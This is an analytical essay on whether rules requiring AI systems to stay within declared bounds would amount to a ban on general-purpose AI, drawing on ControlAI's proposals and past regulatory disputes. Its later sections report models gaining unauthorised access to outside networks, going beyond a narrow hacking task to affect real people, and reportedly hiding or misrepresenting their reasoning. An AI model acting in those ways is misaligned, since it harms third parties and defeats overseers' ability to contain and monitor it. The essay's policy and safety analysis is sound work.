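# Would Requiring AI Systems to Stay Within Declared Bounds Ban General-Purpose AI?

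## What would a bounded-operation rule require?

A bounded-operation rule legally requires the developer of an AI system to declare limits on its operation and demonstrate that it stays within them. The idea comes from older kinds of engineering, where builders are expected to know in advance how something will behave and when it will fail. Andrea Miotti, founder and director of the campaign group ControlAI, compared AI with bridges in Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from late 2024. An engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold, but AI developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and may still be finding new abilities a year later.

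Such a rule would probably cause little argument if every AI system did one job. The dispute is about general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks, including many its developer did not list in advance, such as drafting a complaint to a landlord or repairing a spreadsheet formula. Most people use it through a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on a general-purpose model and accepts open-ended requests. Regulators have few precedents to copy because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, most AI risk-management standards predate these systems and deal with narrow AI.

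### Tasks, inputs and resources

A developer could declare three kinds of limits. A task bound limits what people may use the system for. An input bound limits the kinds and amounts of data the system may receive. A resource bound limits the computing power, time, memory, money, tools or network access the system may use.

Miotti's example of an easy case, a neural network that looks for cancer in medical scans, involves all three. Its developer trained it only on pictures of cancer, it accepts only images and produces only text, and it has no connection to anything that could run code. The developer can therefore be fairly sure that it will not break into other computers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is much more powerful, but it outputs only protein structures. The developers of these systems need to do little extra work to establish bounds,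 because the limits follow from the design.

A general assistant has no such design limits. Its developer can still declare a bound, for instance that the assistant answers only questions about tax. But the underlying network has also learned a great deal of chemistry, and a user who disguises a chemistry question as a tax question may get an answer. The developer can declare the bound in a sentence, but demonstrating it requires evidence that the assistant stays inside the bound when users try to get around it. The kinds of evidence vary a lot in strength. A developer might offer test results, records showing that certain material never entered the training data, or a design that gives the system no way to do the forbidden thing.

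The most demanding standard would be a mathematical guarantee. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, is trying to make such guarantees practical. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes a programme that aims to provide a quantitative guarantee that an AI agent will stay within agreed specifications for a given application. Suggested early applications include balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and allocating capacity in a mobile phone network. In all these settings, engineers can write down what counts as a failure, which is harder to do for "help the user with whatever they ask".

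### Models, systems and deployments

What a developer has to bound depends on what the law regulates, and for ChatGPT that could be at least three things. The model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers used to turn text, images or sound into text. The system is the product OpenAI has built around that network: standing instructions, filters on questions and answers, memory of earlier conversations, and tools for searching the web and running code. A deployment is that product as offered to particular users for particular uses, such as when a hospital gives its clerks ChatGPT to draft appointment letters.

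Bounding a deployed system is different from bounding a model. OpenAI could remove web search from the system in an afternoon, and the hospital could restrict its deployment to a fixed set of letter templates. Neither step would change what the model could do if someone ran it elsewhere with other tools. A rule that requires bounded deployments therefore demands much less of a developer than one that requires bounded models, even if both rules use the same words. The EU's AI Act already treats AI systems and general-purpose models separately, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes.

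### ControlAI's prohibition on unbounded AI

The clearest published version of a bounded-operation rule comes from ControlAI. Its roots go back at least to *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any AI system. *Taking control* also proposed "affirmative safety evaluations", in which developers would have to show that risks stay below an acceptable level, rather than regulators having to show that they don't. In October 2024 ControlAI published a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. Its first stage, Phase 0, aims to prevent superintelligence (AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks) for at least 20 years. Phase 0 would ban AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the environment their developers run them in, and unbounded AIs. It would also require licences for models above a certain size.

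ControlAI broadly wants developers to be able to say before deployment what a system will and won't be able to do under stated conditions. Miotti more or less conceded on the podcast that "unbounded" is an odd word for what ControlAI has in mind, but disagreed that it simply means general. Under the narrower demand Miotti described, a developer need only give a demonstration for each "capability of concern", such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or revealing classified information about nuclear weapons. The developer would choose how to do this. One acceptable demonstration would be a guarantee that the model had seen no chemical data in training and had not worked out any chemistry from its other training data.

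ControlAI then condensed the plan into a short brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Under the heading "No Unbounded AIs", the brief prohibits anyone from developing or deploying "AI systems for which there are no safety cases". It explains safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". The legal definition of an unbounded system therefore depends on whether its developer can produce such an argument, and does not mention tasks, inputs or resources.

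The nuclear industry, among others, was using safety cases long before the AI debate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be acceptably safe "in a given operational context". Typically the developer writes the case ahead of a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide. Because the argument applies to a particular context, the hospital's letter-writing deployment could have a convincing safety case while the same model, connected to the open internet, had none.

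Safety cases can also rest on quite different grounds. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four groups:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe at all;
- it might be able to, but control measures around it would prevent that;
- it could cause one despite the controls, but there is good reason to trust that it will not;
- for systems much more capable than people, credible AI advisers judge it safe.

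The cancer scanner and Miotti's model without chemistry are both plain cases of inability. But ControlAI's brief requires an argument that the AI *won't use* a dangerous capability, which is weaker than an argument that it has none. Read literally, that wording would let a developer rely on control measures or on trustworthiness. The brief leaves open how much a regulator would accept, since it leaves an AI Safety Board to define the key thresholds and capabilities and does not say how strong an argument must be to count as robust.

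ControlAI states that this prohibition would apply even to models too small to need a licence, as would its prohibitions on superintelligence, on escape from designated environments, and on AIs improving AIs. If a developer breached them, a regulator could withdraw licences, delete the system or pursue criminal charges. The rule against escape is the closest the brief comes to a resource bound, since it would let the regulator forbid access to outside networks even if the system's owner had authorised it.

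### The three licences

ControlAI proposes three licences alongside the prohibitions. Two of them depend on amounts of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed.

A developer would need a licence to train any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. To get one, the developer would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that turned out to pose an unacceptable risk.

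Cloud providers and data centres running above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know who their customers are. This threshold is low enough that about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor of 2023, reach it at their peak rating. A facility running at that speed would need a little over three years to complete one training run of 10^25 FLOP.

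The application licence is for developers who build products on a model that already has a training licence. It is meant to catch modifications that make a licensed model more capable, and applications with no significant upgrade would get automatic approval.

None of these calculations bounds a system's operation in the sense used above. A developer needs a licence to exceed 10^25 FLOP, whereas the cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 was a ceiling.

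### How the versions differ

ControlAI has issued the brief in several editions, and the differences in wording change what the rule requires. The general edition bars systems that are *able* to escape their designated environments. The UK edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* bars the act of escaping, so a developer could comply by making the environment more secure. It also drops the wording about what the AI "won't use" and requires only a robust safety case "regarding capabilities of concern", which leaves it unclear whether the developer must argue about what the system can do or what it will do.

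The American edition, ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), comes closer to a task bound. It revised the application licence for the White House office, which was collecting views for a national AI plan in March 2025. Applicants would have to declare the purposes and sectors for which the model would be used. A footnote explains that a company could otherwise develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use of it. However, the text sets no maximum number of purposes and does not require applicants to show that the product would fail or refuse outside them. The proposal's prohibition on unbounded AIs does require a demonstration, but it concerns dangerous capabilities and involves no list of tasks, so neither provision is a complete bounded-operation rule.

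The sources also differ on when the requirement applies. The briefs forbid anyone to *develop or deploy* a system without a safety case. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign page for the public, requires a company to demonstrate, before running an AI, that the AI will not use forbidden capabilities. On the podcast, Miotti spoke of what a developer should know before deployment. These demands are very different for a trained network, because much of the evidence for a safety case comes from testing the finished model, which requires running it.

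The most recent text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, departs from the approach altogether, with no safety-case requirement and none of the three licences. It makes developing superintelligence a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and defines superintelligence by its capacity to defeat or sideline the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data, against material improvement in four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. MLex (2026) reported that ControlAI had drafted the bill and that the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it to the UK parliament on 8 September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms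 that Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law.

This moves much of the burden of argument from developers to the government. Under the briefs, a developer who cannot make the safety case must stop. Under the bill, the government would have to publish the threats it is guarding against and its evidence that the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary. Developers would still bear some of the burden, because in a prosecution for recklessness the court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. But the bill would not require anyone to declare what an AI system is for.

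Other proposals set the limits differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has called for licensing of the most advanced general-purpose systems, with developers having to prove that a system is suitable for release. Another of its proposals sorts systems into risk tiers by how far they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the tier determines the requirements for training and deployment, including safety cases. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is in Tier 2 because it is very general and reasons at a human level. A 2024 California bill, which Clymer and colleagues cite, provided for a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities, which is a version of the rule with no list of tasks. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats boundedness more as a way of building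 AI than as a condition for licensing it.

### The objection and the two replies

Critics object that a general assistant is meant to handle requests its developer did not foresee, so no developer could list its tasks in advance or prove that the assistant will keep to them. If so, a law that required such a list or proof for a licence would be a de facto ban on general-purpose AI. It would not prohibit any product by name, but no developer could comply and still offer a general assistant.

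Some advocates reply that this is the aim, at least for the most capable general systems. Others reply that a developer can bound a general system without listing everything it may do.

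## When does a licence condition amount to a ban?

Every licence condition keeps some products off the market, so critics need a way to tell a strict condition from a ban. Older disputes over nuclear power stations in California, genetically modified crops in Europe and car exhausts in the United States can help. In all three, producers or their governments complained that no realistic effort would get a product approved, and they were right to different degrees.

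### California's nuclear moratorium

In 1976 the California legislature barred the state's Energy Commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the commission found that there was a demonstrated, federally approved method of permanently disposing of high-level waste. No such method existed. Researchers had looked at burying the waste in salt deposits, sinking it into the seabed, placing it under ice sheets and firing it into space, while utilities kept their spent fuel in pools of water next to the reactors. Even if the commission did find that a method qualified, the legislature could nullify the finding.

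The law did not forbid nuclear power outright. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications noted in *AB 2647* (2026) that California's statutes still declare a policy of encouraging nuclear energy wherever feasible. The condition nevertheless stopped new plants. It depended on the state of waste technology and on a federal decision, so a utility could do nothing to satisfy it, however well it designed its plant.

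Long planning times made this worse, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). A new plant needed 12 to 14 years of advance planning, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before it gave notice that it intended to apply. The trial court found that investing further in the hope that somebody would solve the disposal problem in time would be "an unreasonable risk". The law therefore stopped projects years before the Commission would have had to refuse them.

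Pacific Gas & Electric and another utility argued that federal atomic energy law overrode the state's condition. The Supreme Court disagreed, accepting California's explanation that its concern was cost. The state had argued that without a disposal method, nobody could estimate the price of dealing with the waste, and full storage pools might force reactors to close. The Court added that a state moratorium based on safety would have been invalid, because Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government. Two justices thought a state could refuse new plants even out of fear of a meltdown. Nobody on the Court doubted that the law stopped construction. In its opinion, the Court called the law a moratorium and concluded that states may let nuclear development be "slowed or even stopped" for economic reasons. A court can therefore uphold a condition while recognising that it is a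 ban in practice.

The Court treated two other parts of the same state law differently. One group of provisions mainly required utilities to gather information for the Commission, and the Court thought it unreasonable to presume that this would deter construction as a moratorium would. Another provision required the Commission to decide, plant by plant, whether there would be enough temporary storage for spent fuel. The Court declined to rule on it because nobody could know whether the Commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate.

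The moratorium has lasted 50 years. The federal government was supposed to begin accepting spent fuel by 1998, but its chosen site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada ran into technical, legal and managerial problems, and the Energy Commission has never made the required finding. In February 2026, Assembly member Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647, which would have let California approve reactor designs federally licensed since 2005 (Insurance Journal, *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban*, 2026). By May, legislators had replaced the proposal with a study (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). The governor later announced that he had signed the amended bill, which leaves the moratorium in place (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026).

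### Europe's unwritten moratorium

The European dispute was about approval rules that applicants had previously met. The EU had approved nine applications for genetically modified crops before 1998, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* by the Global Farmer Network, which sided with farmers who wanted the crops. From October 1998 to August 2003, the EU approved none. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, alleging a moratorium, though EU law did not contain one. The EU argued that it had a right to assess the risks carefully before letting products onto the market, according to a summary by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

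A WTO panel found in its final report, issued in September 2006, that there had been a moratorium on approvals. According to a summary on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental law, the panel called the moratorium general because it affected every application pending in August 2003, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel attributed it to acts and omissions by a group of five member states, the European Commission, or both. The finding therefore rested on how officials had behaved over several years. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the moratorium as a political decision to approve nothing more until stricter rules were in place.

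The finding was narrower than it may sound. The panel did not examine whether genetically modified products were safe, as a news report reproduced in GMWatch's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* points out. It also classed the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay approvals. *Panel Report on EU-Biotech*, a post on a trade-law blog, objects that a moratorium is a ban whether or not anyone has written it down. I

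 think the blog post is right about the effect on a seed company, which could not sell its product while it waited. But this moratorium could end without any change to the wording of a ban, since there was none. By the time of the ruling the EU had taken decisions on ten applications since the case began, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*, and the Commission called the ruling obsolete.

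### Cars and the catalytic converter

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is the standard example of a technology-forcing rule. Such a rule requires more than industry can do when it passes, so that industry will develop the means to comply. Earlier federal limits on car exhausts had followed existing technology, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The 1970 Act required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models were allowed to. According to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*, the industry called the standards technically impossible.

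Congress knew that carmakers might not be able to meet the emission standards in time, so it let them apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a single one-year suspension. An applicant had to show that the technology was not available. The EPA also had to find that the company had tried in good faith, that a suspension was essential to the public interest, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated that the technology was available.

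Several companies applied in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, had data from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the standards, and none had completed the 50,000 miles for which a car had to keep meeting them. He refused the applications anyway, relying on a calculation that the big manufacturers would probably meet the standards.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA administrator. It accepted that he could rely on a forecast but found this one too weak. He had estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford he used factors of about 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, whereas the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. General Motors had done little testing of the most promising catalytic converters, so he started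 with the emissions of a GM car without one and estimated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would reduce them. The Academy itself had concluded that the technology was not yet available. The court also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. Wrongly refusing to suspend the emissions standards could cause serious economic damage, while wrongly suspending them would probably mean modest extra pollution for a year.

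Ruckelshaus decided again in April 1973, in a ruling that the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The evidence had improved a lot in eleven months. Six GM cars had completed 50,000 miles; three met the standards and two more came close. He thought that models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He now worried mainly about production, because the industry would need more than ten million catalysts in a year and had no significant experience of mass-producing them. Some catalyst suppliers shared this worry, and he gave their view weight because a delay would cost them money.

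He therefore granted the suspension but set interim limits. In California, which accounted for about a tenth of the country's new car sales, the limits were strict enough to require catalytic converters.

| Limit or level | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim 1975 limit outside California | 1.5 | 15 |
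| Interim 1975 limit in California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Catalytic converters appeared on 1975 models. According to the timeline *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, Congress had already postponed the full standards in 1974 at the industry's request. It postponed them again in 1977, and new cars first met the amended standards in 1981. The carmakers could not meet the original deadline, as they had said, but they were wrong that the cuts were impossible.

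### Four questions to ask of a rule

These cases suggest four questions for deciding whether a licence condition is a de facto ban:

1. Can anyone comply now?
2. If not, could they comply with foreseeable effort?
3. Does the regulator have discretion, and how is it likely to use it?
4. Does a useful version of the product remain lawful?

A single real approval is strong evidence that applicants can comply with a rule. Europe's nine approvals showed that applicants could satisfy the written rules. The one clean test car in America was much weaker evidence, because nobody had shown that it would stay clean for 50,000 miles. But the fact that nobody can comply yet doesn't settle whether a rule is a ban, since this was true of both the Clean Air Act and California's nuclear law.

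The second question depends heavily on who has to do the work. Carmakers could redesign their own engines, buy better catalysts and measure how many grams of pollutant they still had to cut. A Californian utility could not build or approve a federal waste repository. A condition that depends on somebody else's success is much more likely to become a ban, especially if the applicant cannot speed things up.

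A regulator's discretion can help or hurt an applicant. The EPA could give carmakers relief by suspending the standards, while European officials used their control over approvals to block products under rules that had previously let some through. California's Energy Commission could not waive the waste condition for a promising plant. When a regulator has a lot of discretion, the text of a rule may not be enough to show whether it amounts to a ban, which is roughly why the Supreme Court would not rule on the temporary storage provision. ControlAI's brief presents the same difficulty because it does not define what makes an argument "robust".

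The answer to the fourth question depends on how broadly one defines the product. International Harvester complained that its light trucks could not meet the 1975 limits because hauling heavy loads required more engine power. The EPA replied that other manufacturers could satisfy the "basic demand" for new cars. The D.C. Circuit was willing to let the law reduce the choice of models and engines, but it rejected the idea that the country could do without new light trucks, and held that Congress had meant these limits for passenger cars. Similarly, a bounded-operation rule that allowed cancer scanners and protein-prediction programs but no general assistants would ban general-purpose AI, though not all AI. A rule that cost assistants some abilities but left them able to handle a wide range of unexpected requests would be more like one that reduced the choice of engines.

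### Temporary bans and technology-forcing rules

A temporary ban and a technology-forcing rule can be almost impossible to tell apart on the day they pass. Both set a condition that nobody can meet at the time, and supporters of both can sincerely expect that somebody will meet it later. When the Supreme Court ruled on California's nuclear moratorium, it would have been reasonable to expect the moratorium to end within a couple of decades, because Congress had recently passed a law to set a schedule for building waste repositories. The difference between the two kinds of rule lies mostly in whether anyone will later be able to meet the condition, which lawmakers can only forecast. The D.C. Circuit insisted on distinguishing "between prediction and prophecy", but even a careful prediction can be wrong.

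A threat to stop a product also works best if companies believe it. The court pointed out that the EPA was never going to shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended, and the Act's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, expected Congress to step in first. This made the rule less dangerous but created a problem for Ford, which was ahead of GM in converter technology. If the government relaxed the limits at the last minute, Ford would have spent money on cleaner cars that performed worse than its competitors'. Companies that expect a late reprieve have less reason to invest early. A legislature that wants to push companies to develop new technology may therefore have to make its rule look much like a ban.

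One difference visible from the start is what producers may do before they meet the condition. The Clean Air Act let carmakers go on selling cars under looser limits for years, so they had both income and a strong reason to solve the problem. California stopped certifying new plants immediately, so utilities shelved their plans. The effect of a bounded-operation rule would depend heavily on whether developers could keep offering their existing assistants while they worked on the evidence, or had to withdraw them until they had it.

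## Could a general assistant meet the rule?

The critics' objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To get a licence, a developer must declare which tasks its system will perform and show that the system keeps to them.
2. People use a general assistant for many tasks that its developer did not foresee, so the developer cannot list them.
3. A description broad enough to cover those tasks would not exclude anything that a regulator wants to exclude.
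4. Nobody can show that a current assistant keeps to a task bound.
5. Therefore no developer could get a licence for a general assistant.

If the law requires a task bound, critics only need to show that no suitable one exists. If one exists, they have to argue that developers could not produce the evidence for it.

The premise about what the law demands fits some proposals better than others. None of ControlAI's briefs would limit a developer to a short list of tasks, so critics of those briefs have to argue mainly from evidence.

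The premise about unforeseen tasks is close to true by definition. It matters for safety because, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, the developer of a single-purpose AI can work out how it might cause harm, but the hazards of a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, depend on what people do with it. Such a model needs stronger evidence of safety than any one application built on it, because it will face more varied demands, and that evidence is also harder to get.

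### Two invented licence applications

Suppose a regulator receives two applications. One is for a tool that summarises hospital discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. The other is for a general assistant that anyone can subscribe to. Both products run on the same general-purpose model. The applications and all their figures are invented.

| Bound | Discharge-letter summariser | General assistant |
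|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise one letter in at most 200 words, under four fixed headings | Narrow version: 40 listed office tasks. Broad version: any lawful writing, research, analysis or programming |
| Input | One typed letter in English of up to 3,000 words, taken from the hospital's records; no instructions from users | Text, images and documents; up to 200,000 words and 20 files per conversation |
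| Resource | 30 seconds and 2 cents per letter; no tools, no memory of earlier letters, no internet access | 10 minutes and $2 per request; up to 50 web pages; code runs only in a sealed environment; no purchases |

Ordinary software can enforce most of the summariser's bounds. One program counts the words in each letter and rejects any that are too long. Another checks that every medicine and dose in the summary also appears in the letter. Showing that the summary is right is harder, but the task limits one source of error. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a language model given a long text to summarise has little opportunity to bring in material from its training, although it can still misread the text.

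The hospital could then ask doctors to compare 3,000 summaries with the original letters. If they found no serious errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000, provided future letters resembled the ones in the test. The regulator might think this good enough, especially if the family doctor also receives the full letter, or it might set a stricter but equally clear requirement, such as 30,000 comparisons.

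The general assistant's input and resource bounds are larger but not much harder to enforce. A server can cut off a request after ten minutes as easily as after 30 seconds. But these bounds exclude few of the uses that worry regulators. Someone can use ten words to ask how to make a poison, and the answer may fit on a page.

The remaining bound, on tasks, has a narrow and a broad version. Under the narrow version, the assistant could draft a letter to a supplier but would have to refuse to help plan a funeral or explain a child's homework. It would be a useful office product but not a general assistant. The broad version allows all of these, but "programming" covers both a script that runs a company's payroll and one that breaks into it. The word "lawful" formally excludes the break-in, but to apply it the assistant would have to judge from a few lines of text whether the user owns the payroll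 system.

The developer could try a longer list. Suppose it sorted a million past conversations into 500 kinds of task and found that these covered 98% of requests. An assistant confined to those 500 would still suit most users, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was general. So there is more room between a useless list and an empty one than critics suggest. But the list would surely include "explain a chemical reaction" and "find the fault in this program", and a dangerous request can fit either description. The developer would need to add exclusions, similar to ControlAI's capabilities of concern, and then show that the assistant respects them.

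### Proof and testing

A mathematical proof would be the most convincing way to show this. Engineers can come close to one for a time limit, because the relevant code is short and they understand it. To prove that a system "never helps anyone to make a weapon", they would first have to define "help" mathematically, then work out how a network with billions of adjustable numbers responds to every possible request. The older approach to certifying aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems depends on a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning.

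*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and calls absolute, provable safety of general-purpose AI "a computational impossibility". The critics don't need such a strong claim, and it is harder to defend. Even if no method can check every possible program, someone might still prove that a particular program is safe. No developer has such a proof for a current assistant or is close to having one, and that is enough for the critics' argument.

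Testing is more practical, but establishing a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of commercial aircraft, which must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of surviving the same number again. To support the aircraft target by testing alone, they would need around a billion hours, which is 115,000 years with one copy of the system or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

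Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they have other reasons to trust the design. If those reasons make them 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, a period of testing without failure can support a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. They can also start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this approach works for systems based on machine learning, because nobody can give the same kind of reasons for trusting them.

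The number of tests is less of an obstacle for an assistant than for an aircraft. Suppose an assistant handles 100 million requests a day and the regulator tolerates one breach of the assistant's exclusions per day. The developer would need about 300 million test requests without a breach to be 95% confident of meeting that target. At a cent each, the tests would cost $3 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But people, or more likely another AI, would have to judge all 300 million answers. The test requests would also have to resemble future requests, including those from people who keep rewording a question until the assistant gives in, and past conversations are a poor guide to what those people will try next.

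### How consistent are current models?

The strongest models can do much harder things than obey a short list of exclusions, but they are worse at doing easy things consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

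These figures probably make the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Miscounting mugs also doesn't breach any bound. One part of the exam does test whether a model follows strict instructions about what to leave out or how to format an answer, which is close to keeping within bounds. But 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, so failures to follow written instructions can account for at most about a quarter.

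The exam is more useful as evidence of how much a regulator can learn from a single test. Developers rely partly on the model to recognise a forbidden request and refuse it. If a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one on an easy question, one refusal is only moderate evidence that the model will refuse a reworded version of the same request. This inconsistency also weakens claims that a model is unable to do something. The five best models all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so a model that fails at a dangerous task four times may still manage it on the fifth.

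*Humanity's First Exam* covers only questions that a model answers in one turn, but many people now use assistants as agents that work through long tasks with tools. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Of the 699 model-task pairings, 26 earned full credit on every run, 14 earned nothing on any run, and 659 fell in between. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were about equally strong overall, but their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. A regulator therefore could not safely assume that evidence about one would hold for the other.

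An assistant might still be able to keep to a task bound, but this evidence shows that a developer would need many repeated, varied tests and would probably have to report a failure rate above zero. The assistant would then pass only if the law allowed that rate.

### Systems that went beyond their tests

Events in 2026 made resource bounds look harder to meet, though they had seemed the easy part of the general assistant's application. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

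One reply is that these incidents show poor engineering, not that the rule is impossible to meet. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, blames flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. The four Anthropic cases give this view some support. The same outside partner built all four tests, connected the models to the internet by mistake, and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is usual in such tests. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". A competent engineer can fix a wrongly configured network. If poor engineering fully explained the incidents, they would support enforcing resource bounds more carefully, and a licence might be a good way to make companies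 do so.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A further incident shows the second fault more clearly. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

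In that test the network connection worked as the testers intended, but the model went beyond its clear and narrow task, so the task bound failed. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, which should help. But this tightens a resource bound because the task bound did not hold, and a general assistant that can't reach the internet is much less useful. The result may overstate the risk from a released product, since the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and asked it to hack something.

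Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people cannot tell a good sandbox (a sealed environment for running software) from a bad one. This is a bigger problem for a bounded-operation rule than the escapes themselves, because the developer would have to show beforehand that the sandbox was good. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company did not discover it until August. A company that takes seven months to notice a breach would have trouble persuading a regulator that no breach had occurred. Still, sandboxes are mostly ordinary software, and engineers could develop standard ways to inspect them. The "poor engineering" reply is therefore fairly convincing for resource bounds and much less so for task bounds.

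Some of the people who would have to write the safety cases are also doubtful. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

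These doubts concern unreleased models, so they are not evidence that today's public assistants would fail. But they suggest that evidence of safety may get weaker as models improve. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. If so, a safety case that depended on reading that reasoning would be worth much less.

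### Strict and lenient readings

Whether a current assistant could get a licence depends mostly on two choices that a legislature would have to make: what the developer must bound (the model, the system or a deployment) and what evidence the developer must give the regulator (a proof, a safety case or test results). The table below assumes that the law accepts a broad task bound with some dangerous uses excluded. If the law instead required a short closed list of tasks, a general assistant would fail regardless of the evidence its developer offered.

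| What the developer must bound | Proof | Safety case | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fail | Depends on the regulator; hardest for the most capable models | Depends on the regulator's pass mark |
| System | Fail | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator: pass if it accepts a realistic failure rate, fail if it wants none |
| Deployment | Fail, unless ordinary software can check every answer | Depends on the regulator; good prospects for low-risk uses | Pass for low-risk uses; otherwise depends on the regulator |

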